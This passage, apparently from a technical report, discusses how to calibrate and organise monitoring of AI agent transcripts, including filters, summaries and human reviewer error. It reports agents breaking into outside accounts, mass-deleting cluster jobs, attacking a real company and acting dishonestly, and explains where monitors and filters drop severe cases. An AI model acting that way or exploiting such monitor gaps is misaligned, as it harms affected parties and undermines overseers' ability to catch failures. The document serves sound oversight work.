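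With a fixed threshold, a surge produces a backlog instead. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) counts the resulting delay as a separate loss, alongside wrong decisions and posts that nobody reviews. If 600 flags arrive each week and reviewers can read 500, the backlog reaches 1,000 after ten weeks and a new flag waits two weeks, which is far too long for a failure class with a one-day target.

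Some graders' scores are too coarse to select a small queue for review. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that sort agent runs into a limited number of risk states. With a 10% false-alarm budget, 25 of 48 test runs raised no alerts, because so many successful agent runs had reached the highest-risk state that alerting on it would have exceeded the budget. A language model that grades from 1 to 10 could have the same problem. If it gives a 10 to 2% of the harmless transcripts, about 20,000 tie for the top score. Pramod and colleagues also use a scale of 1 to 10, but they average several gradings of the same action. This gives finer distinctions but requires more model calls.

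### Protecting the most severe failures

A single ranked queue is risky if the score is unreliable for one kind of critical failure, because those failures will keep ranking too low. The developer can reserve some places in human review for transcripts found in other ways. The division below is an example.

| Route to a reviewer | Places | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores overall | 400 | None |
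| Lower threshold for critical failures | 25 | Needs its own known failures |
| Irreversible actions on outside systems | 15 | Somebody has to maintain the list |
| Middle band, after a third grader | 50 | 1,000 more grader calls |
| Random transcripts that the graders dropped | 10 | Almost never finds a failure |

The main drawback is that the 100 lowest-ranked transcripts in the original queue lose their places. If together they contain half a severe failure on average, the ranked part of the queue gives reviewers 16.6 failures instead of 17.1. The other routes make up for this loss if together they add one failure for every two million transcripts. Some reserved places may also go unused in a quiet week, so the developer should release them to the main ranking before the batch closes.

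**Critical failures need a lower threshold** under the cost rule. If missing a critical failure costs $10 million and missing a serious one costs $100,000, the break-even probabilities are 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 5,000. The developer should therefore review possible critical failures on much weaker evidence. But each additional threshold adds false alarms. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) found that seven fraud detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean traffic, together sent 47% of it to review, so it set the limit on false alarms for the combined score instead. A developer with several severity classes should likewise set one limit across all of them.

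**Rules for irreversible actions** escalate transcripts regardless of their score. A rule might cover every transcript in which an agent publishes software, moves money, deletes a backup or submits a form to an outside organisation. It would apply to both the malicious package on PyPI and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, even if a grader thought they were harmless. But the number of flags depends on how often agents take such actions, and the developer can't adjust it with a threshold. If 0.2% of transcripts contain one, the rule produces 2,000 flags, four times the size of the queue. Restricting the rule to outside systems might reduce that to a manageable number. The developer could also use the broader rule to send transcripts straight to the second grader, which would add about 2,000 calls to that grader and, at its usual false-positive rate, about 100 reviews.

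Two thresholds create a **middle band** of transcripts for another grader to read. Transcripts above the upper threshold go to a person, and those below the lower one are dropped. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that two likelihood-ratio thresholds are the best way to limit both kinds of error when a grader may leave cases undecided. If a single threshold can meet both limits, the two thresholds coincide and there is no middle band.

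Suppose the 1,000 transcripts just below the second grader's threshold contain one of the 1.9 failures that it drops. A third grader that catches 80% of failures and passes 5% of harmless transcripts would add an average of 0.8 failures and 50 harmless transcripts to the queue. This gain exceeds the half a failure lost from the main ranking. But the band can be too wide. When Kramár and colleagues widened the band of cases that their probe passed to a language model, the error rate eventually rose again.

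**A random bypass** sends reviewers a few random transcripts that the graders dropped. Ten transcripts from the second grader's discards have about a 0.2% chance of including a severe failure, and ten from the first grader's have about a 0.001% chance. The bypass is therefore a poor way to find failures, but without it reviewers label only the transcripts that the graders kept. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* warns about this problem in social media moderation, where a classifier that learns from reviewers' decisions gets no labels for posts that were not sent to them. The bypass can also reveal common grader errors, such as dropping every transcript in a particular language.

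### Thresholds from a few known failures

So far the example has assumed that the developer knows how sensitivity changes with the threshold. In practice, the developer may have only a couple of dozen known severe failures, too few to estimate this relationship in any detail. The developer can still set a threshold with a guaranteed average miss rate.

Suppose the developer grades all 19 known failures, sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores, and flags every transcript that scores at or above it. If a new failure resembles the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the new one scores below the threshold is at most 1 in 20.

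Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), extends this argument to other targets and other kinds of error. For missed failures, the developer picks a maximum miss rate and uses the highest threshold for which:

(known failures missed + 1) ÷ (known failures + 1) ≤ maximum miss rate

Adding 1 to the misses allows for the possibility that the grader will miss the next failure too. The formula determines how many known failures the threshold may exclude:

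| Known failures | Misses allowed for a 10% target | Misses allowed for a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | Must flag everything |
| 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 39 | 3 | 1 |
| 99 | 9 | 4 |

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied a version of this to driver warnings. With 50 to 70 dangerous situations from a public driving dataset, they kept the miss rate within the theoretical limit and the false-alarm rate well below 1%. They recommend having somewhat more known failures than the minimum, or about 30 for a 5% target miss rate. The method suits rare failures because it uses only the dangerous examples, so the guarantee still holds if failures are far rarer in use than in the developer's collection.

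A bad grader can meet the target too. Luo and colleagues replaced the score in a robot-grasping test with random numbers, and the miss rate stayed within the limit because the system raised an alarm on 90–95% of the successful grasps. A single odd failure with a very low score could likewise force a pipeline's threshold down so far that it flags too many harmless transcripts. If 30% of harmless transcripts score above that threshold, the first grader will send 300,000 of them on for further review. The developer should check how many transcripts a threshold flags before adopting it. If there are far too many, the developer should look for a better grader rather than quietly raise the threshold and keep the 5% claim.

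The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 failures the developer might have collected, so the miss rate with its actual set may be higher. Even if the assumption about resemblance holds, there is a 38% chance (0.95^19) that the true miss rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it's above 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, the developer needs 59 independent known failures with none below the threshold, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

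The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. One of Gao's benchmarks had 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, but a 10% limit would have required 29, so the procedure set no threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both the average guarantee and the high-confidence version on errors in mathematical reasoning. Both kept missed detections within the chosen limit, though the strictest limits caused many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the high-confidence version when a single failure would be very harmful and enough examples are available, but severe failures seldom provide enough examples.

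A fixed human queue creates another difficulty because the guarantee requires that lowering the threshold never causes a new miss. This holds for a single grader, but not for a whole pipeline with limited places for human review. In the earlier example, lowering the first threshold reduced the share of failures reaching reviewers from 85.5% to 84.2%, because the second grader had to become stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the true error rate can exceed the target by almost any amount.

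One suggested repair counts each known failure as missed if the pipeline would miss it at the current threshold or at any lower one. This restores the guarantee but can be very cautious, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) examines weaker conditions under which the original method still works. Most developers will find it simpler to apply the method to each grader separately and let the queue length vary. With a 5% limit for the first grader and a 10% limit for the second, measured on failures that the first passes on, the two together will miss at most 15% on average. If the resulting queue is longer than reviewers can handle, the developer knows that its staffing can't meet its targets.

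### Whether the next failure resembles the known ones

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the known failures and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Severe failures may violate this assumption for several reasons.

A threshold set at the lowest score among known failures can be too high. If people found those failures because a grader flagged them, they will have higher scores than failures nobody has noticed. Cases that the developer plants can cause the same problem, because they can be more obvious than real ones.

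Known failures can also be near copies of one another, especially if they come from one source, as Anthropic's four break-ins did. If a developer's 19 transcripts come from only four separate incidents, the argument supports a 1 in 5 chance of missing the next incident, rather than 1 in 20. Luo and colleagues add that misses may be correlated even when the guarantee holds. They consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. An AI developer is in the company's position, because a model that fails once in a way the grader misses may repeat that failure many times.

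The guarantee can fail completely under new conditions. For the attention probe that missed most of the long attacks, Kramár and colleagues had chosen a threshold without using any long prompts. A developer who had calibrated that threshold on short attacks for a 10% miss rate would have badly underestimated the miss rate on long ones.

Angelopoulos and colleagues bound how much the miss rate can rise when future cases differ from past ones, but the bound adds up the differences over all the known failures and quickly becomes too loose to use. A rough calculation is more informative. Suppose 80% of future failures resemble the known ones and the grader misses 5% of those, while the other 20% are of new kinds and it misses all of them. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 20%, or 24%. Collecting more of the familiar failures would barely lower this rate.

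The developer can partly test the assumption by leaving out one kind of failure at a time. For example, it can set the threshold using only the break-ins and check how many known data deletions fall below it. If half do, the 5% figure applies only to break-ins, and the developer should set a separate threshold for deletions. If there are only three known deletions, only a threshold that flags everything can guarantee a miss rate below 25%, and rules that escalate deletions regardless of score are better protection.

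## Filtering and ranking flags before people see them

Even with well-chosen thresholds, graders often produce more flags than reviewers can read, and many of those flags repeat each other. Before anyone reads them, developers therefore remove known kinds of false alarm, merge duplicates, group similar cases, summarise long runs and rank what is left. This saves a lot of reading, but each step can lose a severe failure that the graders caught. In the running example, both graders flag 17.1 of the 20 failures. If the processing then lost one in ten of those, pipeline sensitivity would fall from 68% to about 62%, even if the graders and reviewers performed as well as before.

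### Anthropic's internal monitoring

Anthropic uses two monitors to check how Claude behaves when the company's own staff use it. Its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* gives flag rates for both, which then ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor that reads only what the model wrote flagged 1.2% of the traffic it examined, and the one that also reads the prompts flagged 1%.

A second stage then filters out common false positives, removing 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. A summarising tool condenses the rest in several layers and picks out the most concerning actions, leaving around 30 transcript summaries a week for a researcher to read. Across both monitors, researchers read about 50 runs a week and escalate some of them.

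The number of summaries is small and roughly fixed, so a flag's chance of reaching a person depends on traffic volume. The table applies Anthropic's rates to three assumed volumes.

| Exchanges examined per week | Flagged | Left after the filter | Summaries shown to a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 30 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 30 |

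One summary can cover several flags, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable. But as volume grows, the summarising and ranking steps have to drop a larger share of the flags left after filtering.

Changing the monitor has a similar effect. The monitor that reads prompts flagged 0.3% of traffic when it gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning, and 1% after Anthropic let it reason first. The two figures are from different periods, so changes in the traffic may explain some of the rise. Still, if the number of summaries stayed at 30, an average flag became about 70% less likely to reach a researcher.

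The pipeline surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took during internal use, along with several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. But two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster did not reach a researcher, even though the monitor had flagged both.

Anthropic thinks the likely cause was the second stage's emphasis on high-risk pathways, the routes to catastrophe that its risk assessment focuses on, such as a model planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company. The accidental mass deletion fit none of these pathways, but it clearly violated what the user wanted, and Anthropic says it would like the pipeline to surface such cases.

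A list of catastrophic pathways is a poor basis for deciding which flags a person should see. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August list has eight pathways, up from six in April. The two additions concern other AI developers and governments, so the list still omits accidental deletion.

The two deletions also show how repeated failures can still go undetected. If the filter dropped both for the same reason, it would probably have dropped a third too.

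Anthropic regularly updates the second stage's filters without measuring how this affects sensitivity. Its only measurement of how many severe cases the second stage loses was a small test with five planted transcripts, which covered only one monitor's flags. This matters more than for an ordinary grader because staff adjust filters often, usually to remove false alarms.

The August 2026 Risk Report describes much the same design. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the monitor that reads prompts had moved to Opus 4.8, the other monitor still used Opus 4.6, and the second stage still surfaced about 50 runs a week. Anthropic widened its offline monitoring later that month, so unless it also increased the time for review, the later steps now have to drop a larger share of flags.

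Outsiders have had little opportunity to check those steps. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the report, so they couldn't examine what the filters had dropped.

### Removing known false alarms

A pattern filter drops flags that match a harmless case reviewers have seen many times. Suppose 150 of the 500 harmless transcripts in the example's human queue show agents deleting temporary files they had created. Reviewers get tired of these, so the developer adds a rule that drops any flag about file deletion. The rule also drops two of the queue's 17.1 severe failures, in which agents destroyed a customer's data.

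| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the queue | 517 | 365 |
| Reading time at ten minutes each | 86 hours | 61 hours |
| Severe failures in the queue | 17.1 | 15.1 |
| Precision | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Pipeline sensitivity | 68% | 60% |

The rule saves 25 hours and raises precision, but it also removes two failures. A developer who tracks only workload and precision will count it as an improvement, and reviewers will probably like it too, since they never see those failures.

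The developer could instead require the log to show that the same run had created every file it deleted. That rule might clear only 120 of the 150 harmless cases, because some logs are incomplete, but it would keep both severe failures for review as long as the logs were accurate. Avoiding the loss of those two failures is clearly worth five more hours of review.

Evidence from cloud security suggests that a filter will often need information from outside the flagged passage to make this kind of distinction. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded once an AI agent checks* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an AI agent changed the rating of 75% of 9,967 automated security warnings originally rated high. About half of the agent's verdicts relied on evidence beyond the flagged item. These results don't establish that the new ratings were right, and a wrong downgrade could cause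 reviewers to miss a severe case.

The filter should also clear individual flags, not whole transcripts. An agent might delete its own files and later, in the same transcript, delete someone else's. Even if the first deletion matches a harmless pattern, the filter should pass on the flag for the second.

### Merging and clustering

One run can produce dozens of flags, especially when a monitor examines each exchange separately. Merging them into one record spares reviewers from opening the same transcript repeatedly. The merged record should keep the highest severity score, because an average can hide one severe flag among many mild ones. If 39 flags have a severity of 2 and one has a severity of 9, the average is about 2.2, which would put the record near the bottom of the queue.

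Merging across runs is riskier because two runs can look like duplicates when they aren't. In Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, the real company the model attacked shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Merging flags by exercise and target name would have put the four runs that attacked the real company in the same record as any harmless runs of that exercise. Merging by network address would have kept the two groups separate.

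Clustering groups transcripts that are similar but not identical, so a reviewer can read a few and judge the rest from those. Suppose the developer sorts the 517 transcripts in the queue into 60 clusters of about equal size and reviewers read one from each. That takes 10 hours instead of 86. If they pick each transcript at random, they will read only about two of the 17.1 severe failures.

If ten break-ins form their own cluster, reading any one of them will lead the reviewer to the other nine. But if each break-in is grouped with eight harmless hacking exercises, the reviewer will usually read an exercise and dismiss the cluster. Choosing the most typical member to read makes this worse, because a severe failure is likely to be atypical of its cluster.

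It's safer to show the reviewer the transcript with the highest severity score in each cluster, along with one chosen at random. Even if the reviewer dismisses the cluster, transcripts above the severity threshold for critical failures should stay in the queue until somebody has read them individually.

### Summarising in layers

Layered summaries let a reviewer read the summary of a day-long run in a minute. A language model might summarise each segment of a transcript, combine those summaries into one for the whole run, and then compare runs to select the most concerning.

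Each layer can leave out the action that made the run severe. If each of three layers keeps that action 95% of the time, all three will keep it about 86% of the time, and reviewers will see 14.7 of the 17.1 failures in a recognisable form. The share could be lower for failures that occupy one line among thousands, since a summary of what a run mostly did will naturally omit them.

An accurate summary can also mislead. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing whether its environment was real, wrongly concluded that it wasn't, broke into outside accounts, and stopped when it realised its mistake. A summary might truthfully report that the model tested its environment and stopped once it found that the environment was real, but leaving out the break-in would make the model's behaviour look careful.

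For this reason, each layer should pass up more than the summary. The developer can attach a list of the run's irreversible actions and the outside addresses it contacted, copied directly from the logs, and the highest severity score with the location of the passage that received it. Later layers can shorten the prose but shouldn't be able to edit these fields. A reviewer who reads "stopped once it found that the environment was real" beside a list of logins to a stranger's accounts will open the transcript.

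### Ranking by more than one kind of risk

After filtering and summarising, a ranking determines which of the remaining cases people review. A single ranking can keep one kind of failure below the cut-off, which is probably close to what happened to Anthropic's two deletions.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after replying. Claude records the kind of harm separately from a priority score for human review, along with whether it refused and a one-sentence reason. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

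That pattern of errors suits a ranking, since most of the missed cases are less important. But misses are measured against another classifier, so a severe case that both miss isn't counted. The figures also may not apply to harm that an agent causes by itself, because the system looks for misuse by people.

Once the type of harm is recorded, the developer can rank cases within each type before combining them. Suppose the queue has 30 places for 500 candidates, of which 300 involve possible sabotage, 150 security and 50 destructive mistakes. An overall ranking that favours sabotage could fill all 30 places with sabotage cases. If the developer instead reserves five places for each type and fills the other 15 from the overall ranking, a mass deletion can get a place by ranking among the top five destructive mistakes. Up to ten sabotage cases would lose their places as a result, so the developer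 shouldn't create more types than the queue has room for.

### OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents

OpenAI does more of the sorting inside the monitor. Its system for monitoring internal coding agents used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the full context, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The model then assigned each alert a severity level. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of runs and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. People review higher-severity cases within 30 minutes.

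A thousand alerts in five months is roughly 45 a week, close to the 50 runs that Anthropic's researchers read. The two companies ended up with a similar number of cases to review despite using quite different designs. If OpenAI's total was 20 million runs, about one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert.

Such a small number of alerts needs much less filtering afterwards, and fewer steps mean fewer places to lose a case. But the severity level now has to filter and rank the alerts, as Anthropic's separate steps do. If the monitor rates a mass deletion as minor, the 30-minute target won't help.

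OpenAI found that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as other cases. This comparison is a useful check for damage that somebody is likely to notice, such as deleted jobs. It provides much less assurance about failures that employees wouldn't notice, which are the ones a developer most needs a monitor to catch.

### A procedure for changing filters safely

The developer should log every dropped flag. Each entry needs the transcript's identifier, the step and version that dropped it, the specific reason, and its severity score at the time. For a merged flag, the entry should also point to the record that absorbed it. The entries are short, so even ten thousand a week take very little storage. When damage is discovered some other way, an engineer can look up whether a filter dropped the case or no grader ever examined it, since the two problems need different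 fixes. Better filters might have surfaced the two deletions from April, but they couldn't have helped with the deletion in the August report, because that agent wasn't being monitored.

The log should run separately from the filters and blocking controls, so that no single setting can turn them all off, as one did during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers. The reasons in the log also have to be specific enough to check, such as "every deleted file was created by this run" rather than "looks benign." Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags on training environments after reviewers wrongly dismissed some.

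Each filter also needs a cap on how many transcripts it can remove. If the deletion rule normally matches 150 transcripts a batch, the developer might set the cap at 200. If 450 match, the filter should stop and alert someone, because either the traffic has changed or agents have started deleting far more than usual. The highest-severity matches can go to reviewers while an engineer finds out why. No pattern filter should be able to drop a transcript with a severity score of 8 or more unless a log confirms that it's harmless. If six of the usual 150 matches score that high, this rule adds an hour of reading.

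Merged records, clusters and summaries should keep the highest severity score of any flag they cover through every later step. This makes the queue somewhat longer, since one mistaken 9 can raise the score of a whole group of harmless flags. A reviewer can correct the mistake in a few minutes by opening the passage behind the score.

The developer should re-test the whole set of filters after each change, because small losses accumulate. Twenty filters that each lose a different 1% of severe failures together lose 20%. Testing any one filter on 100 known failures would show a single loss, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck.

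Part of the re-test doesn't require known failures. The developer can run the old and new filters over the same stored flags and list the cases they treat differently. If the new version drops 40 transcripts that the old one passed, a reviewer can read all 40 in under seven hours before the change goes live. The developer should also rerun every past incident that the pipeline dropped. Anthropic would start with the two mass deletions, and any new filter that dropped them again would fail the re-test.

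## How human reviewers miss rare failures, and how to organise their work

After the filters have run, people read the remaining transcripts, 517 in the running example. The example has so far assumed that reviewers miss 20% of the severe failures among them. That is more than any other stage loses, so it matters whether the figure is realistic and what would reduce it. Most of the evidence comes from people who search images for rare things, such as tumours in mammograms (breast X-rays) or weapons in luggage.

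### People miss more targets when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search artificial luggage for targets. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of ways to organise screening. The effect occurs even when people can look at each image for as long as they like. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among those who show it.

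Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists. The added cases raised the share with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting, knowing they were in a study.

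| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory readers knew that no patient depended on them, but that should have made them less careful, if anything, and they still missed fewer cancers.

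Failures make up 3.3% of the queue in the running example, which is between the rates in the two conditions, so a 20% miss rate seems a reasonable guess. The miss rate would probably be higher without the second grader, because reviewers would face 10,019 transcripts with a prevalence of 0.19%, lower than that of cancer in breast screening. Better filtering therefore gives reviewers less to read and may also make them less likely to miss the failures they see.

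### A stricter standard and an earlier stop

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate and false-alarm rate are the searcher's sensitivity and false-positive rate. The function z converts a rate into a distance along a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 88% becomes about 1.17. A higher d′ means people are better at telling targets from everything else. A higher criterion, c, means they need more evidence before they report a target.

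*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while d′ didn't reliably change. The shift was about as large for professionals as for novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the studies used a prevalence of 2–5%, which matches the human queue in the example, and few went below 1%.

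The clinic results fit this account only partly. By the formulas above, the radiologists' criterion rose from −0.28 to 0.16, but their d′ also fell, from 1.79 to 1.37. If only the criterion had changed, a 30% miss rate would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, not the 20% observed. Chance could explain some of the gap, because there were only 50 healthy cases, each read once in the clinic.

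People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe's model has a second threshold, which sets how long people search before giving up, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. A transcript reviewer could similarly read only the opening, the ending and a few tool calls. The developer can check for this if the reading software records which parts of a transcript each reviewer opened.

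*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (June 2026) proposes a rival explanation, that people disengage from a search more often when there is rarely anything to find. If that's right, varied work and breaks might help more than telling reviewers to be less strict.

*No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes two experiments in which threatening targets were just as subject to the prevalence effect as harmless ones. A developer shouldn't assume that a reviewer will notice a rare break-in just because it is serious.

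### When judges widen a category instead

Rarity can also lead reviewers to flag harmless cases. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people coloured dots one at a time and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Participants also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned participants and paid them to resist.

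*'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) found a weaker version of this effect with short written statements. In the experiment, 138 students judged whether each of 240 statements described a mental illness. For about half of the students, the share of clear cases fell from 33% to 4% during the task, and those students became slightly more likely to count ambiguous statements as illness. The experiment had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect that small.

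Feedback seems to determine which effect appears. According to Caruso and colleagues, people who learn after each judgement whether they were right become stricter as targets become rare, while people who get no feedback become less strict or don't change. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices and experts tried to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Both groups became stricter at low prevalence when they got feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it.

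Reviewers are therefore likely to show the prevalence effect when they search long transcripts and are repeatedly told that their suspicions were unfounded. Most pipelines create these conditions, because investigators tell reviewers about false alarms, but nobody tells them about failures that everyone missed. Reviewers are more likely to widen their definition of a failure when they judge borderline behaviour by a vague standard and get no feedback on their verdicts.

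Both could happen in one team, with reviewers overlooking a break-in while treating milder and milder exaggerations as serious. This wider standard would use up investigators' time and make bad behaviour appear to rise when the models hadn't changed, though it wouldn't directly hide a severe failure. To detect the shift, the developer can mix the same 20 borderline transcripts into the normal queue every few months and have reviewers regrade them. If they called 5 of them serious in January and 11 in June, their standard has widened.

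### Long sessions and tired reviewers

Unlike the prevalence effect, which doesn't depend on how long somebody has been working, the vigilance decrement is psychologists' term for the way people can miss more as a session goes on. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss more submarines after about 30 minutes. In studies published in 1948, Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance fell after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Rules for airport baggage screeners still call for a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

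The jump of a clock hand is over in an instant, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The same is true of a transcript, so a reader whose attention lapses can go back.

English screening centres have two readers examine each woman's mammograms in batches, typically of about 35. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomised the batches of 1,194,147 women to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. If readers became less attentive towards the end of a batch, opposite orders should have caught more cancers, because one reader would see early the images that the other saw late. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference well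 within chance.

However, the share of women whom an individual reader wanted to recall for further tests did fall, from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th case, with no fall in the cancers found. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the same readers over longer sessions, counting cancers that appeared within three years. Sensitivity held steady over 200 cases, false alarms fell, and the average time per case dropped from 74 to 55 seconds.

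Becoming stricter may have done no harm because the readers started out recalling women on very weak signs. In a Norwegian study that the same analysis describes, correct recalls fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false recalls fell by 19%. Transcript reviewers who already escalate very few cases could miss real failures if they became even stricter, so a developer should compare how often reviewers escalate early and late in a session.

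Long working days, as distinct from long sessions, are associated with more major errors. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of trainee radiologists working more than ten hours at a stretch. Their reports contained major errors in 2% of cases from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major errors on longer shifts and with heavier workloads. Breaks at least make people feel better. In *Take a break*, 45 mammography readers worked through 40 three-dimensional scans over nearly two hours, and those without a break reported more fatigue and blinked more slowly.

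It's better to let reviewers choose when to take breaks and to cap their total reading time at perhaps five hours a day. In an airport study, screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. There is little reason to impose a 30-minute limit on transcript reviewers, which would interrupt them after three transcripts.

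### Deferring to the grader

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical experiments, including one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product's would be, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias but not how often it would cause errors in practice.

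An automated tool can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI.

This can happen even in the human queue, where a grader has flagged every transcript, because the grader may have flagged the wrong passage. Suppose it marks a passage in which an agent exaggerated a test result but misses a later one in which the agent logged in to a stranger's account. A reviewer who checks only the marked passage will correctly judge it minor and close the case.

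AI support can still help overall. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each case and also marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

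| | AI-supported | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers found between screenings could be chance, but the trial showed that AI support wasn't appreciably worse on that measure, which was its aim. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial is much stronger evidence than the small experiments on automation bias, and it is a reason not to hide everything the machine produces. But it doesn't support letting a grader drop transcripts unread, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial also can't separate the benefit of the markings from that of the triage.

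Other researchers have hidden the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each case without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

For transcripts, a sensible compromise is to show reviewers the passages that the grader cited but withhold its score and explanation until they record a provisional verdict. Reviewers can then see the score and explanation and change their verdict, and the system keeps both versions. If reviewers change 30 verdicts in a week and 28 move towards the grader's view, someone should check whether those changes were right. The log extracts that accompany each summary list outside contacts and irreversible actions, which can prompt reviewers to look beyond the cited passages.

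### From images to transcripts

No published experiment seems to have measured the prevalence effect in people reading AI transcripts, or compared content moderators' miss rates at different prevalences. The findings therefore have to be extrapolated from quite different work, such as reading mammograms. An English screening reader spends a median of 36 seconds on a woman's mammograms, and experts can sometimes sense that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second. A reviewer can't take in a transcript at a glance, because they have to read it in order, follow what the agent was trying to do and decide whether it had permission.

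The shift towards a stricter standard probably carries over, since it appears in many tasks, including matching faces and spotting road hazards. It comes from what people expect to find, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 60 flags in a row will expect to dismiss the next one. Stopping early may be an even bigger problem with text, because there is much more to skip. The size of the effect is unknown.

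Concept change and automation bias have more direct support, because some of the experiments on them used written material. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through written cases with a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained planted errors reasoned less accurately. In another trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Checking a written argument can take as much thought as working out the answer, so reviewers may find a grader's fluent explanation harder to use well than a mark on an X-ray.

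### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

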